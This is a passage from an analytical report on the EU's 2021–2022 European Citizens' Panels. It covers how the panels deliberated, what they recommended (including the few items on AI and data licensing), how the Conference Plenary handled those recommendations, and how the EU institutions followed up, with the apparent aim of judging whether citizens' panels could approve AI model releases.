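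In 6 of the 16 subgroups observed during the first session, in Strasbourg, at least one person never spoke. Online, this was true of 9 out of 12. These figures count subgroups, not people, so as few as six people out of about 190 may have been silent in Strasbourg, and nine out of about 140 online. In the third session, a few outspoken people largely drove the recommendations in 6 of the 12 subgroups observed.

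Facilitators didn't prevent this, partly because they were too busy. In the first two sessions they had to lead the discussion, take notes and manage the spreadsheet, and online it could be hard to see who wanted to speak. The organisers added note-takers for the third session, which helped. On average, facilitators spoke for about half of the speaking time in the online subgroups, but one spoke for 59% of it and another for 29%.

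Members were much happier than these observations might suggest. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement, except in the second row, which shows the share who disagreed.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had an opportunity to express their view | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| My views were ignored (share disagreeing) | 84% | 85% | 88% |
| I had enough information before the event | 68% | 64% | 71% |
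| I had enough time to weigh the evidence | 58% | 56% | 65% |
| Number of members who answered | 344 | 381 | 662 |

After the third session, 95% of respondents also said they had felt respected during the discussion. Only about half of members answered the first two surveys, and members who had not spoken may have been less likely to reply. But 95% of members answered the third survey, so the high satisfaction at the end was not simply due to unhappy members not responding.

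The surveys and the observations are compatible, because a person can have the opportunity to speak and not take it. Some members told their subgroups that they did not know enough to contribute. The observers saw no clear pattern of people from particular backgrounds speaking less, but this finding is weak because the evaluators had no data on members' ethnicity or other sensitive traits to compare with the observations.

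### What members did with expert advice

Most members found the experts useful, but in the third and final session, members referred to something an expert had contributed in only 3 of the 12 subgroups observed. They more often argued from personal experience and other sources. Experts may still have had an influence through the orientations, which members had written months earlier, soon after hearing from the experts.

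In 8 of the 12 subgroups, members tried to support their recommendations with facts. Every subgroup used the fact-checking service at least once, though only four used it regularly. Jones and colleagues judged that the service worked well, while the High-Level Advisory Group called the contribution of experts and fact-checkers marginal. They disagreed partly because they applied different standards. Fact-checkers could answer the questions members thought to ask, but they could not make up for what members had never learned about a subject.

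The experts' task was close to impossible in the time available. The High-Level Advisory Group says that each talk lasted ten minutes and that the organisers had not properly briefed the speakers on what to do. When experts visited the subgroups to answer questions, they often used the time to finish their presentations. Speakers improved in the second session, when some used practical examples and explained the trade-offs between solutions.

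Familiarity with a topic also seems to have mattered. Members weighed the pros and cons of draft recommendations in most of the subgroups observed, but did so more on subjects such as a European army or social security than on digital policy. Jones and colleagues think people could relate to the former more easily, which is a bad sign for a panel on AI. In one subgroup, though, the facilitator and other members helped an elderly woman who was struggling to join a discussion of data protection by asking her about it from her own point of view. Her answers led them to improve the recommendation.

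### Did the organisers steer the panels?

The institutions that convened the panels had an interest in hearing that citizens wanted more from the EU, so it is reasonable to ask whether the organisers pushed them to say so. The venue is the most visible reason for suspicion, since members began their work in the European Parliament, after speeches from European politicians. Jones and colleagues accept that using the Parliament saved money and suited the topic, but suggest a neutral building in future because the setting could prime people to favour European solutions.

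Some experts also took sides, although the organisers had asked them to be impartial and most were. One member told interviewers that some experts ended with a "personal pro-European message" that influenced the subgroups, and Greubel and Stratulat heard from several members that speakers had promoted their own views. The range of speakers was also narrow. Most were academics or practitioners in EU policy, while farmers, businesses and others affected by those policies did not appear.

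These experts had unusual influence because members had little other information. The organisers sent out no proper explanation of what the EU does, what powers it has or how it makes decisions, because they wanted members to start from a blank page. As a result, members sometimes recommended things the EU was already doing or had no power to do. The questions probably favoured integration, though members' lack of knowledge alone need not have done so. Members discussed what the EU should look like in 2050 and how it could get there, and the guidance for recommendations asked them to explain, preferably, why EU-wide action was necessary. Members could still argue that the EU should do less, but this format made it harder.

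Staff had the most direct control over content when they sorted the ideas overnight. Jones and colleagues saw staff misunderstand some ideas because they read them out of context, often only in machine translation. Members could object on Sunday morning, and sometimes did, but they had an hour, which was enough to catch a bad label and hardly enough to reorganise the whole list. On Panel 2, members disagreed about whether to merge "gender equality" with "non-discrimination". A show of hands was unclear, so the organisers moved the question to the online platform, where each option got about 45 votes.

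However, Jones and colleagues found no significant case of a facilitator imposing content. Members supplied nearly all the ideas, and only seven of the citizens interviewed said they had not always felt in control of the discussions. Observers noted isolated incidents in the second and third sessions when a facilitator, short of time, gave a summary that seemed to leave out some members' views. One interviewee said that sensitive subjects such as illegal immigration were hard to bring into the process.

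This is good evidence that facilitators did not dictate the recommendations. It is weaker evidence against the complaints about the venue, the questions and the sorting, since these shaped the discussion before facilitators began speaking or overnight. It is impossible to say how much they changed the results, because nobody ran a second panel with a neutral venue and different questions, and the members probably leaned towards the EU from the start.

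Members also had no real chance to choose whom they heard from. In the Irish assembly on abortion, by contrast, members selected a second round of expert witnesses after hearing the first. Jones and colleagues recommend the same for future European panels, with more time between meetings so organisers can find the people members ask for. They also want staff to sort ideas in public, or at least show members in detail how they sorted them.

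## What did the panels recommend, and what became of it in the Conference?

The four panels voted on 203 recommendations in their final sessions and adopted 178 of them, or 88%.

| Panel | Voted on | Adopted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: economy, social justice, education, digital policy | 51 | 48 | 3 |
| 2: democracy, rule of law, security | 42 | 39 | 3 |
| 3: climate, environment, health | 64 | 51 | 13 |
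| 4: EU in the world, migration | 46 | 40 | 6 |
| Total | 203 | 178 | 25 |

The numbers of recommendations adopted come from the Conference on the Future of Europe's *Report on the Final Outcome* (2022). *EU citizens' panel recommends European citizens' panels* gives the number put to the vote in Panel 2, and EU Reporter's *Future of Europe* (2022) gives it for Panel 3. The number for Panel 4 comes from an account by EIPA, a public administration institute that helped to host Panel 4's last session. Panel 1's number is the sum of the adopted and rejected recommendations in its published list.

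### What members asked for

Some recommendations were bold. In Conference on the Future of Europe's *European Citizens' Panel 1*, members called for minimum wages tied to the cost of living, earlier retirement for people in demanding jobs, assisted death under a set of rules, and the same marriage and adoption rights for every family in the EU. In Conference on the Future of Europe's *European Citizens' Panel 2* (2021), members called for a binding EU-wide referendum on exceptionally important matters and a new discussion about a European constitution. They wanted the EU to be able to suspend funds to a country for any breach of the rule of law, whereas the existing regulation covers only breaches that affect the EU budget. They also suggested renaming the Council the "Senate of the European Union", because people could not tell the institutions apart.

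Panel 3 recommended phasing out intensive animal farming, banning advertisements for products that are "not sustainable at all", and giving free dental care to children and people on low incomes. The Conference on the Future of Europe's *European Citizens’ Panel 3* (2022) also includes a recommendation to amend Article 4 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union so that the EU and its member states would share power over health care. Panel 4 set conditions for future EU armed forces, which it wanted mainly for self-defence, and proposed more power for Frontex, the EU's border agency, with audits to prevent abuses. The Conference on the Future of Europe's *European Citizens’ Panel 4* (2022) also includes a recommendation to end unanimous voting among the member states, except on admitting new members and changing the EU's fundamental principles.

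Other recommendations were too vague to carry out. Panel 2 recommended that politicians be "more responsible in representing the citizens", without saying what they should do differently. Panel 3 recommended financial incentives for a circular economy, in which people reuse and recycle materials, but its justification was mostly about retraining people who lose their jobs.

The total of 178 also overstates the number of separate ideas. Panel 1 adopted two recommendations on minimum wages and two on tax harmonisation, because different subgroups had written them. Panel 2, which was supposed to discuss democracy and security, adopted three on farming because the organisers had let members start from a blank page.

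Meyer-Ohlendorf (2022), in *The Conference on the Future of Europe*, assessed the recommendations on climate and energy for the Ecologic Institute, an environmental think tank. He found that only a few could move EU policy forward, including those on intensive farming, advertising and farm subsidies. Most were vague or repeated existing policy, and some, such as the one on extending protected natural areas, asked for less than EU law already required. Members also said nothing about several of the most disputed questions, including when to stop burning coal, subsidising fossil fuels or allowing short flights.

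Meyer-Ohlendorf was looking for recommendations that would push climate policy further. This is a demanding standard, since a panel can reasonably endorse an existing policy. But such an endorsement is useful only if members know the policy exists. Because the organisers had told members little about what the EU was already doing, many of these repetitions of existing policy were probably accidental.

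### Artificial intelligence and digital technology

Only three of the 178 recommendations dealt directly with AI. Each treated it in a different way:

- Crime: Panel 2 wanted the EU institutions to do more to protect people and organisations from cybersecurity breaches and from the use of AI "for criminal purposes". They would work through national cybersecurity centres and the EU's own cybersecurity agency. Members explained that citizens felt helpless and did not know what the EU was doing about these threats.
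- Translation: Panel 2 also recommended developing AI translation further and making it more accessible, in order to reduce language barriers and strengthen a common identity. Its members had just spent three weekends talking to one another through human interpreters.
- False information: Panel 1 wanted a law requiring social media companies to use machine-learning algorithms that show users how trustworthy a piece of information is and direct them to fact-checked sources. Experts would check that the algorithms worked properly. Members preferred this to removing content, which they feared could lead to censorship.

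The published lists contain no voting figures for individual recommendations, so the only known result for these three is that each won at least 70% of the votes cast. Two of the three are requests for more use of AI. None of them covers whether a developer should need permission to train or release a system, who should test it beforehand, or when an authority should be able to stop it.

We can't infer from this silence what members would have said if asked. Panel 2 voted in December 2021 and Panel 1 in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made general-purpose AI familiar to most people. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but neither panel's recommendations refer to it. Members chose their own digital subjects and concentrated on personal data, false information, online safety and access to the internet.

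The panels' recommendations on personal data are more relevant to approval. Panel 2 wanted every organisation that processes personal data to hold an EU licence and undergo an independent audit each year. An organisation would lose its licence after two consecutive violations, or immediately after a serious one. Panel 1 proposed a compulsory certificate showing that a website complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A body with no links to national governments or the private sector would issue it. Panel 1 also wanted a new EU agency to punish offenders by limiting their operations and fining them in proportion to their turnover.

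So at least 70% of those voting on Panel 2 were willing to make companies get permission in advance and to withdraw it if they broke the rules. This is the closest any of the panels came to an approval power. It suggests that ordinary Europeans don't find licensing technology companies outlandish, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, because the licence would concern privacy and a regulator would issue it, not a group of citizens. Members also do not seem to have worked out how this would operate in practice. Any business with a customer list processes personal data, so taken literally, the recommendation would require licences for millions of firms, and it exempts none.

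### How the vote worked

Before the vote, members received machine translations of the English drafts in their own languages. Moderators read each recommendation aloud in English, interpreters translated it, and everyone voted through an online form. A committee that included two volunteers from the panel supervised the count.

A recommendation needed 70% of the votes cast. Abstentions did not count, so it could pass with the support of much less than 70% of those present. If 165 people were present and 40 abstained, for example, 88 votes (53% of those present) would be enough.

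A subgroup of 12 to 14 people wrote each recommendation, so in a room of 165, more than nine in ten voters had not written the text they were voting on. They had been able to comment on the draft, but many had heard experts on different subjects. The vote was a useful check on what a dozen people had agreed among themselves, but voters often knew little about the matter, and on Panel 3 they had 64 recommendations to vote on.

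The high pass rate could mean that members had found common ground. They may also have been reluctant to reject what other subgroups had spent a weekend writing, or found vague texts easy to support. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because proposals as controversial as assisted death, equal marriage rights and an end to most unanimous voting also passed. But without voting figures, we can't tell whether these barely reached 70% or passed easily.

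### What a 70% threshold does and doesn't protect against

A high threshold makes it unlikely that a panel will adopt something unpopular because of chance in who was selected. It gives much less protection if the people who agree to attend differ from those who refuse. The following figures are illustrative, not results from the panels.

Suppose that 65% of the population supports a proposal and that 165 people, drawn at random, vote on it. The proposal needs 116 votes to pass. On average it will get 107, and it will pass about 9% of the time. If supporters are more willing to attend, so that each participant is 75% likely to support it, the average rises to 124 votes and the proposal passes about 93% of the time, even though public opinion is the same.

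The same skew matters much less when the public is evenly divided. If it lifts support from 50% to 60%, the proposal still passes less than 1% of the time. The danger is greatest for proposals with support close to the threshold. The 2021–2022 panels were probably more favourable to the EU than the public was, so their recommendations to expand the EU's powers are the most worrying.

This calculation assumes that nobody changes their mind. Panel members are supposed to change their minds if they hear good reasons, so a gap between their vote and public opinion is not a fault in itself. But a vote at the end cannot show how much of the result reflects what members learned and how much reflects what they already believed when they arrived.

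For a panel with approval power, the choice of default would matter even more than the skew, because it would decide many cases in advance. The Conference's rule favoured inaction, since a proposal with 69% support failed. If 65% of the public wanted an AI model released, a panel that needed 70% to permit the release would usually keep it off the market, while a panel that needed 70% to forbid it would almost always let it go ahead, because only 35% would be against it.

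### What the panels rejected

Two of the six recommendations that failed on Panels 1 and 2 concerned minorities. Panel 1 rejected a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing minority rights, such as an office where people could lodge complaints. Panel 2 rejected an advisory board, directly elected by minorities, with a veto on minority issues. Panel 2 did adopt a recommendation to reward companies that meet anti-discrimination criteria, including quotas for minorities, which suggests that the majority had some interest in minorities. Members who rejected the board may have objected to the veto, to separate elections or to the vague definition of "minority issues".

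The same problem affects most of the failures, because members had to accept or reject each package whole. Panel 3 adopted a recommendation to tax unhealthy food but rejected one that combined higher taxes on meat and sugar with an information campaign, a nutrition score and warning signs on "very unhealthy foods (such as tobacco products)". Members may have objected to the meat tax, or to the classification of tobacco as a food. The panel's other rejected recommendations included cooking lessons in schools, stricter limits on alcohol and tobacco advertising, and water prices that would rise with consumption.

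Panel 1 rejected a "Web ID" that would have stored people's sensitive data and made it available only to the authorities and the police. It also rejected a suggestion that public figures set an example by stretching for a few seconds at events in the Parliament.

Members of Panel 2 rejected a rotating body of about 100 citizens, with equal numbers from every country, that would "discuss and inform" major EU decisions. But they adopted a recommendation for citizens' assemblies every 12 to 18 months, chosen by lot and established by binding law. The adopted text says that "decision-making will be in the hands of citizens", though it lets the EU institutions ignore or reject the result if they justify doing so. Members therefore seem to have wanted assemblies that were stronger than their own panel, with a guaranteed existence and a right to an answer, but they did not clearly ask for these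 assemblies to have the power to overrule elected politicians.

### The Plenary

The panels' recommendations went next to the Conference Plenary, which had 449 members if every seat was filled.

| Component | Members | Agreement required? |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 108 | Yes |
| National parliaments | 108 | Yes |
| Council | 54 | Yes |
| European Commission | 3 | Yes |
| Ambassadors from the European panels | 80 | No |
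| National panels and events, and the European Youth Forum | 28 | No |
| Regional and local representatives | 30 | No |
| Economic and Social Committee, employers, unions and civil society | 38 | No |

The Plenary worked by consensus rather than by counting votes, and the rules defined consensus as agreement between at least the first four components in the table. The Commission's three members could therefore block a proposal, but the 80 ambassadors could not. If citizens clearly disagreed, the final report had to record it. This gave them some leverage, because a published objection would have embarrassed the institutions, which had advertised the exercise as led by citizens.

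The organisers had chosen the ambassadors by lot from members who volunteered at each panel's first session, before the panel had written any recommendations, so an ambassador might later have to defend a text that he or she had voted against. Ambassadors were also further removed from the general population than other panel members were, since they had agreed first to join a panel and then to give up more weekends.

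Nine working groups, one for each of the Conference's topics, did most of the drafting. A typical group had 12 members from the European Parliament, 12 from national parliaments and six from the Council. The 20 ambassadors from Panel 1 covered three groups, or about seven people per group if they spread out evenly, while those from the other panels covered two groups each. In each group, a chair and an ambassador serving as spokesperson prepared the drafts with help from the Common Secretariat. Politicians could propose amendments, and the groups also drew on the national panels and the online platform.

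Panels 2 and 3 presented their recommendations on 21–22 January 2022, and Panels 1 and 4 on 11–12 March. The Plenary began shaping its own proposals on 25 March and had finished the drafts by 9 April. Politicians and ambassadors therefore had only about four weeks to deal with the 88 recommendations from the last two panels. The public could not watch the working groups online until 20 January.

In February, the High-Level Advisory Group urged the organisers to let the panels deliberate again before the Conference ended, and to explain more clearly how the Plenary would work. Instead, panel members had an online meeting on 23 April, where the ambassadors told them what had happened to their recommendations and heard their reactions. By then the drafts were two weeks old, and the final Plenary was six days away.

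Relations between citizens and politicians were sometimes tense. Jones and colleagues found that the citizens had expected to be at the centre of the Plenary, but the politicians had not expected this. They recommend more preparation for both sides, including training for politicians in how to work with ambassadors. At one point the ambassadors stood up in the Plenary in protest. Citizens also asked for changes to how the Plenary worked, with support from the team that had designed the panels, and in some cases they blocked changes that politicians wanted to make to the proposals. In their closing statement, the citizens called the experience "incredible and unique" and said they were proud of the outcome, but added, "We did not always get an answer to our questions."

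### From recommendation to measure

On 30 April 2022 the Plenary agreed on 49 proposals, which contain 326 specific measures. Democracy International's *Ambitious final proposals adopted as the Conference on the Future of Europe* gives 325. The measures outnumber the recommendations partly because the Plenary split some long recommendations into several measures, and partly because it added ideas from elsewhere.

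The final report cites all 178 recommendations as sources for its 49 proposals. This is a better result than most citizens' panels could hope for, and it shows that politicians did not simply discard what they disliked. But a citation doesn't show how much of a recommendation's content was kept, and the results are more mixed when the wording is compared.

Politicians kept some requests intact, including at least one that would be hard to carry out. Panel 3's call to amend Article 4 so that the EU would share power over health care became a measure with the same demand, even though it would require treaty change.

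The Conference both strengthened and weakened Panel 1's recommendation on tax harmonisation. The panel had asked for the same fiscal rules across the EU, with some leeway for countries to set their own. The final measure calls for harmonised and coordinated tax policies and adds that the Council should be able to decide on tax by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Panel 1 had not asked for that, though it fits Panel 4's recommendation to end most unanimous voting. The measure also notes that, according to other citizens' recommendations, taxation is a matter for individual countries. Governments for and against harmonisation could therefore both cite it.

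Panel 2 recommended a common voting age for European elections but did not say what it should be. The Plenary kept the idea of a common age. Elsewhere in its proposals, it mentioned voting from the age of 16, but said only that this "should be discussed".

The measure on the president of the Commission would give citizens a greater say in who gets the job, either by direct election or through a system of lead candidates, in which European parties name their choices before the election to the Parliament. It did not come from the European panels, and none of Panel 2's recommendations on reforming the EU mentions it. Including it was not improper, since the Conference had other sources, but it would be wrong to cite it as something the 800 people asked for. The same caution applies to the 49 proposals as a whole.

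The change most relevant to approval power was to Panel 2's recommendation on citizens' assemblies. The Plenary kept the regular meetings, legal basis, random selection and duty to give reasons for rejecting a result, but left out the sentence that put decision-making in the hands of citizens. In its place, the measure describes citizens' involvement as a basis for decisions by elected representatives, and says that the EU is founded on representative democracy. The panel's text had been ambiguous about who would have the final say, and the Plenary gave it to politicians.

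Inclusion also meant less when a recommendation proposed little change. Meyer-Ohlendorf credits the panels with shaping the Conference's outcome and notes that the Conference endorsed all of their climate and energy recommendations, but he expected these to have little effect on EU policy.

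## What did the EU institutions do with the results?

The presidents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission received the 49 proposals on 9 May 2022. The Council concentrated on measures that needed no treaty change, the Commission included many of the measures in its programme of new laws, and the Parliament asked for a convention to rewrite the treaties. By December 2023 the Council was reporting that the "overwhelming majority" of the measures were complete or under way. This claim is hard to accept as stated, because many of the laws it referred to were older than the recommendations.

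### What the Council counted as possible

The General Secretariat, the Council's civil service, issued a preliminary technical assessment a month after the Conference closed and an updated assessment on 30 November 2022. For each measure, officials set out what the EU was already doing and which treaty article, if any, would allow it to do more. They concluded that the EU could carry out "nearly 95%" under the existing treaties. The rest would need treaty change, at least in part, and fell into 18 kinds. These included:

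- sharing power over health and education between the EU and its member states
- obliging every country to recognise a right to marriage and adoption, for instance for same-sex couples
- holding EU-wide referendums
- ending unanimity among national leaders and in military decisions
- electing the president of the Commission directly
- renaming the EU institutions.

Each of the four panels had at least one of its boldest recommendations on the full list.

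The figure of 95% is slightly too high. The Secretariat's footnotes list the measures that belong to each of the 18 kinds of change. Without duplicates, there are 26 such measures, or 8% of the 326, which leaves 92%. The Secretariat did not show its calculation, but 18 is 5.5% of 326, so officials probably counted kinds of change as if they were measures. Agence Europe's *Conference on Future of Europe follow-up, EU Council experts identify 18 measures* also treats them as the same thing.

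Three percentage points matter little, but the count also gives every measure the same weight, which is a bigger problem. A measure to make 9 May a public holiday counts as much as one that covers the direct election of the Commission's president, a right for the Parliament to propose laws, and more power for the Parliament over the budget. The 26 measures also belong to 16 of the 49 proposals, so the EU could not fully carry out about a third of the proposals without treaty change.

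A change can also be "possible under the treaties" but unlikely. On tax and most foreign policy, every government has to agree. The treaties' "passerelle clauses" let governments switch a policy area from unanimity to majority voting without a formal amendment, but every government must agree to use one. The Secretariat was right that these routes are legal, but a single government can block them.

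In June 2022 the Council decided to prioritise measures the existing treaties allowed. It found 23 on which it could act alone, without waiting for a Commission proposal, on subjects such as media literacy, languages and sport. It had the least excuse for delay on these, but in its assessment of December 2023, a year and a half after the Conference, the Council reported only that work on them was "ongoing".

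### The Commission's four kinds of reply

The Commission answered on 17 June 2022 with *Putting Vision into Concrete Action*, which sorts its replies into four groups. The first covers laws and schemes already in place, or nearly so, and the second covers proposals that the Parliament and the Council were already negotiating. The third covers proposals the Commission was already planning, though it promised to take the Conference's ideas into account. Only the fourth covers partly or wholly new work, including on mental health, nutrition, the environmental footprint of products, the darknet and cryptocurrency mining.

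In September, von der Leyen announced a first batch of proposals in her State of the Union speech. The Commission then put them in its work programme for 2023, according to the European Commission's *A unique pan-European democratic exercise*. The Commission also promised to hold more citizens' panels before some of its major proposals.

Officials later told panel members that the 2023 programme was "directly and indirectly" related to 35 proposals. An indirect relation is easy to find when the proposals cover nearly everything the EU does. In their *Open letter to the European Commission* (2022), panel members complained that the programme brought back many of the Commission's earlier ideas and only afterwards attributed them to citizens.

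### Influence or coincidence?

The table lists what the institutions or their representatives presented as answers to the Conference. The simplest way to check these claims is to compare each item's date with those of the panels, which first met on 17 September 2021 and adopted their recommendations between December 2021 and February 2022.

| Presented as an answer to the Conference | What had already happened |
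|---|---|
| Directive on women on company boards | The Commission proposed it in 2012 |
| Directive on minimum wages | The Commission proposed it in October 2020 |
| The EU's seven-year budget | The EU adopted it in December 2020 |
| AI Act | The Commission proposed it in April 2021 |
| European Climate Law | It took effect in July 2021 |
| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority | The Commission set it up the day before the first panel met |
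| Council conclusions on sport and sustainability | Ministers approved them in April 2022, before the Conference's final report |

In 2022 the institutions were fairly open about this. The Commission labelled its first group as existing initiatives, and the Council's officials wrote that laws such as the AI Act "anticipate" the Conference's measures. But by December 2023 the Council had listed the directives on wages and company boards among its "main achievements" in following up the Conference. The same list included the sport conclusions, although the assessment was supposed to cover the period after 9 May 2022.

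Even if the institutions started work on a law before citizens recommended it, the recommendation can still change the law while politicians are negotiating it. Judging citizens' influence therefore requires knowing both whether the institutions had already planned an action and whether they later changed it in the direction citizens wanted. The answers differ across three cases.

#### Mental health

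Mental health is probably the best case for the Conference's influence. In June 2022 the Commission put it in its fourth group, for new work. Von der Leyen announced an initiative that September, and the Commission published it in June 2023. The Conference was not the only possible cause, since the pandemic had drawn attention to the subject and the Council mentions a call of its own in its account of the initiative. The initiative was also only a communication, a policy paper that obliges nobody to act. Still, the Commission had not planned it before the Conference and publicly linked it to the Conference within six weeks of the Conference's end.

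#### Pesticides

Panel 3 wanted farmers to use far fewer chemical pesticides, and the Plenary turned this into a measure. On 22 June 2022, six weeks after the Conference, the Commission proposed a law on pesticide use. But it had already announced in November 2021, before Panel 3 voted in January 2022, that it would revise these rules by 2022, so the proposal may not have been a response to the panel.

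The proposal also failed. The Parliament voted it down on 22 November 2023, and the Commission withdrew it the following year. Yet the Council's table of all 326 measures, dated 7 December 2023, still describes discussions on this measure as ongoing in both the Council and the Parliament, even though the Parliament had already rejected the main law meant to deliver it.

#### Artificial intelligence

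One measure called for "trustworthy and responsible use" of AI, with safeguards for transparency and against biased algorithms. The Council's table lists the AI Act as the response. The measure came from a Plenary working group and the online platform, not from the European panels, and the Commission had proposed the Act a year before the Plenary agreed on the measure.

*Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022) records that the Council settled its negotiating position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022. The final law has rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. But negotiators wrote most of those rules after the release of ChatGPT, and the Conference had not asked for them, so the Act is not evidence that a European citizens' panel has shaped AI law.

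The table also contains looser matches. Another measure was human oversight of AI decisions in the workplace. The Council replied that a planned directive on platform work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app, "largely" covered this. For most employees, who don't work through such platforms, the officials pointed to existing privacy law. The reply to a measure on open-source software began with a Commission paper from 2013.

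There seems to be no independent count of how many of the 326 measures the EU has carried out. The available totals vary widely and come from the institutions, which chose what to count as a match. At the feedback event in December 2022, Commission vice-president Margaritis Schinas told citizens that 80% of the Conference's proposals had "crystallized" in the budget framework, which the EU had adopted nine months before the panels first met.

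### The Parliament and the missing convention

The Parliament asked for more change than the other institutions did. On 9 June 2022 it voted by 355 to 154, with 48 abstentions, to call for a convention, in which national and European politicians would draft amendments to the treaties. It also submitted two amendments of its own. One would have let national leaders use the passerelle clauses by a qualified majority, so that no single country could block their use.

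Before a summit that June, a group of ambassadors and other citizens' representatives also asked national leaders to open a convention. JEF Europe's *Citizens' representatives call for Treaty change* reproduces their statement. JEF Europe campaigns for a federal Europe, so it had its own reasons to publicise the statement. In September, von der Leyen backed a convention.

The Parliament adopted a full set of amendments on 22 November 2023, the same day it rejected the pesticides law. They would extend majority voting, give the Parliament the right to propose laws and let it nominate the president of the Commission. They would also make public health a shared power, as Panel 3 had wanted. But the vote was close, with 291 in favour, 274 against and 44 abstentions, and 120 more members voted against than 17 months earlier.

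It is now up to national leaders to decide whether to call a convention on amending the treaties. This takes only a simple majority in the European Council, or 14 of the 27 countries, so no single government can block it, but too few governments have wanted a convention. All 27 countries would have to ratify any amendments.

On the day the Conference closed, 13 governments, mostly Nordic, Baltic and central or eastern European, issued a joint paper opposing "premature" attempts to start treaty change. Six others, including Germany, Italy and Spain, replied within days that they were open to treaty change. France's president also supported a convention. The Czech government, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2022, then asked all member states for their views. Its summary of the replies does not name countries, but it gives a fair idea of the arguments.

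Most governments thought a convention premature and wanted to use the existing treaties first. A significant number were open to treaty change later or under certain conditions, because it might help the EU act or admit new members. Others disliked the idea more generally. They expected a long and complicated process that would distract from urgent work while Russia was at war with Ukraine, and that might fail. The worry about failure has some basis, since French and Dutch voters rejected a draft EU constitution in 2005.

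Governments were also divided on the passerelle clauses. Several were willing to consider majority voting on matters such as sanctions, tax or energy, while others wanted to keep their vetoes in some of the same areas. This makes "possible under the existing treaties" look optimistic, because governments would have to agree to use the clauses on these subjects.

Since then the argument for reform has shifted from the Conference to enlargement, as the EU prepares to admit countries such as Montenegro. According to Agence Europe's *Work in EU Council on an internal reform of EU* (2025), the Polish government reported in June 2025 on the Council's reform work, all of it within the existing treaties. The report did not discuss the unanimity rule. Agence Europe called the Parliament's request for a convention "dead in the water".

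Little had changed by late 2026. Duff (2026) recalls in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* that the Commission admitted in March 2024 that there was no consensus on how to govern an EU of more than 30 members, and that national vetoes were blocking the use of options already in the treaties. The New Union Post's *EU enlargement decision-making must change to avoid failure* (2026) reports that Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, wants the Commission to propose treaty change itself.

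On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed reducing the number of commissioners and the use of unanimous voting, but diplomats expected governments to refuse, according to Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026). National leaders met on 15 and 16 October. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach to internal reform in their conclusions. More than four years after the Conference, there has been no convention.

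### What the citizens were told

On 2 December 2022 the institutions invited panel members back to the Parliament in Brussels to hear what had happened to their work. About 530 people came, including members of the national panels. Missions Publiques, which had helped run the European panels, published a largely positive account that emphasises the new panels and the speakers' criticism of unanimity.

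Perle Petit's *In EU Citizens' Panels, the institutions must not leave citizens behind* (European Policy Centre, 2022) is much more critical. It describes an audience that arrived eager and became openly frustrated during the day. Citizens wanted to know which proposals were in the Commission's programme and which needed treaty change, but speakers gave them totals and general statements about Europe. Speakers took six or more questions at a time, so many went unanswered, and some politicians used the questions to promote their own policies.

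The institutions also disagreed in front of the citizens. When someone asked about a convention, Mikuláš Bek, the Czech minister who spoke for the Council, replied that some governments strongly favoured treaty change but a majority did not. He added that all of them agreed "this winter" was a bad time to begin. Members of the Parliament argued that treaty change was urgent. Petit thought this disagreement left citizens unsure whom to believe.

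The officials could have answered at least some of these questions, because the Council's Secretariat had finished its updated assessment two days earlier. The assessment listed every measure that needed treaty change. Panel members would have learned more from a two-page summary of it in plain language than they did from the day of speeches.

A group of panel members published open letters to the Commission and the Council on the same day, which JEF Europe (2022) reproduced in full. Petit counts 96 signatories, but some names appear more than once, and the true figure is just under 90. About half were ambassadors, so more than half of the 80 ambassadors seem to have signed. The signatories knew the process best and had invested the most in it, so they can't be assumed to speak for the other 700 or so panel members.

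The signatories welcomed the Commission's plan for more panels. But they accused the Commission of choosing the easy proposals and leaving out the ambitious ones without explaining why, and feared that politicians were using them as a "fancy cover" for other interests. They were harsher about the Council, which had never answered when citizens asked it in March 2022 which recommendations it supported. The Council's own account partly supports this complaint. According to that account, its representatives at the final Plenary thanked the citizens and took note of their recommendations without commenting on the substance.

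Some of what they wrote goes too far. They wanted the Commission to implement "ALL proposals", which it had no legal power to do and the institutions had never promised. They also told the Council that the Parliament could not have influenced the panels because their members had no contact with politicians, but Guy Verhofstadt, who later represented his political group in negotiating the Parliament's call for a convention, had addressed the first panel at its opening. Their request for a clear reason whenever the institutions did not carry out a proposal, however, was modest and feasible.

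### Sorting or choosing?

The institutions' response can be read charitably. They received 326 measures of very uneven quality, and it made sense to begin with what the law allowed. Where a measure matched existing policy, such as the minimum wage directive, officials had little to add. In about 300 pages, the Council also published a reply to every measure, which few governments have done for a citizens' panel.

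The less charitable reading is that each institution found in the results what it already wanted. The Commission found support for its legislative programme, the Council found that treaty change was hardly necessary, and the Parliament found a mandate for amendments that would increase its own power. Verhofstadt objected to the other institutions' percentages. In a statement published by his political group, Renew Europe (2022), he argued that following up the Conference was "not a numbers exercise" and that doing it fully required a convention. But the Parliament was selective too. Its members had been ready to commit the institutions to treaty change before any citizen had been recruited.

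Both readings predict much the same behaviour on easy measures, so the long lists of matching laws are little help in choosing between them. A better test is whether any institution opposed something before the Conference and accepted it afterwards because citizens had asked. Examples are hard to find. The mental health initiative was new, but no institution had opposed it. Where citizens wanted something that many governments opposed, such as fewer vetoes, those governments did not change their position. The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, though the first explains much of the sorting.

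Judged by their effect on decisions, the 2021–2022 panels did poorly. They probably added a few items to the Commission's agenda and gave supporters of existing plans another argument. It would be easier to check whether a panel's decision on one AI model was followed than to check 326 measures, since the company either releases the model or doesn't. But if the panel only advised, an authority could follow it when they agreed and overrule it when they didn't, and the cases where they agreed wouldn't show the public whether the panel had any influence.

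## Have the European panels held since then had more influence?

The Commission's later panels have a shorter route into policy than the 2021–2022 panels had, but there is little evidence that they have changed its decisions. Von der Leyen announced them on 9 May 2022, the day the Conference closed, and promised that citizens would make recommendations "before we present key legislative proposals". The first panel met that December, and the ninth finished on 22 November 2026.

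### One topic and one client

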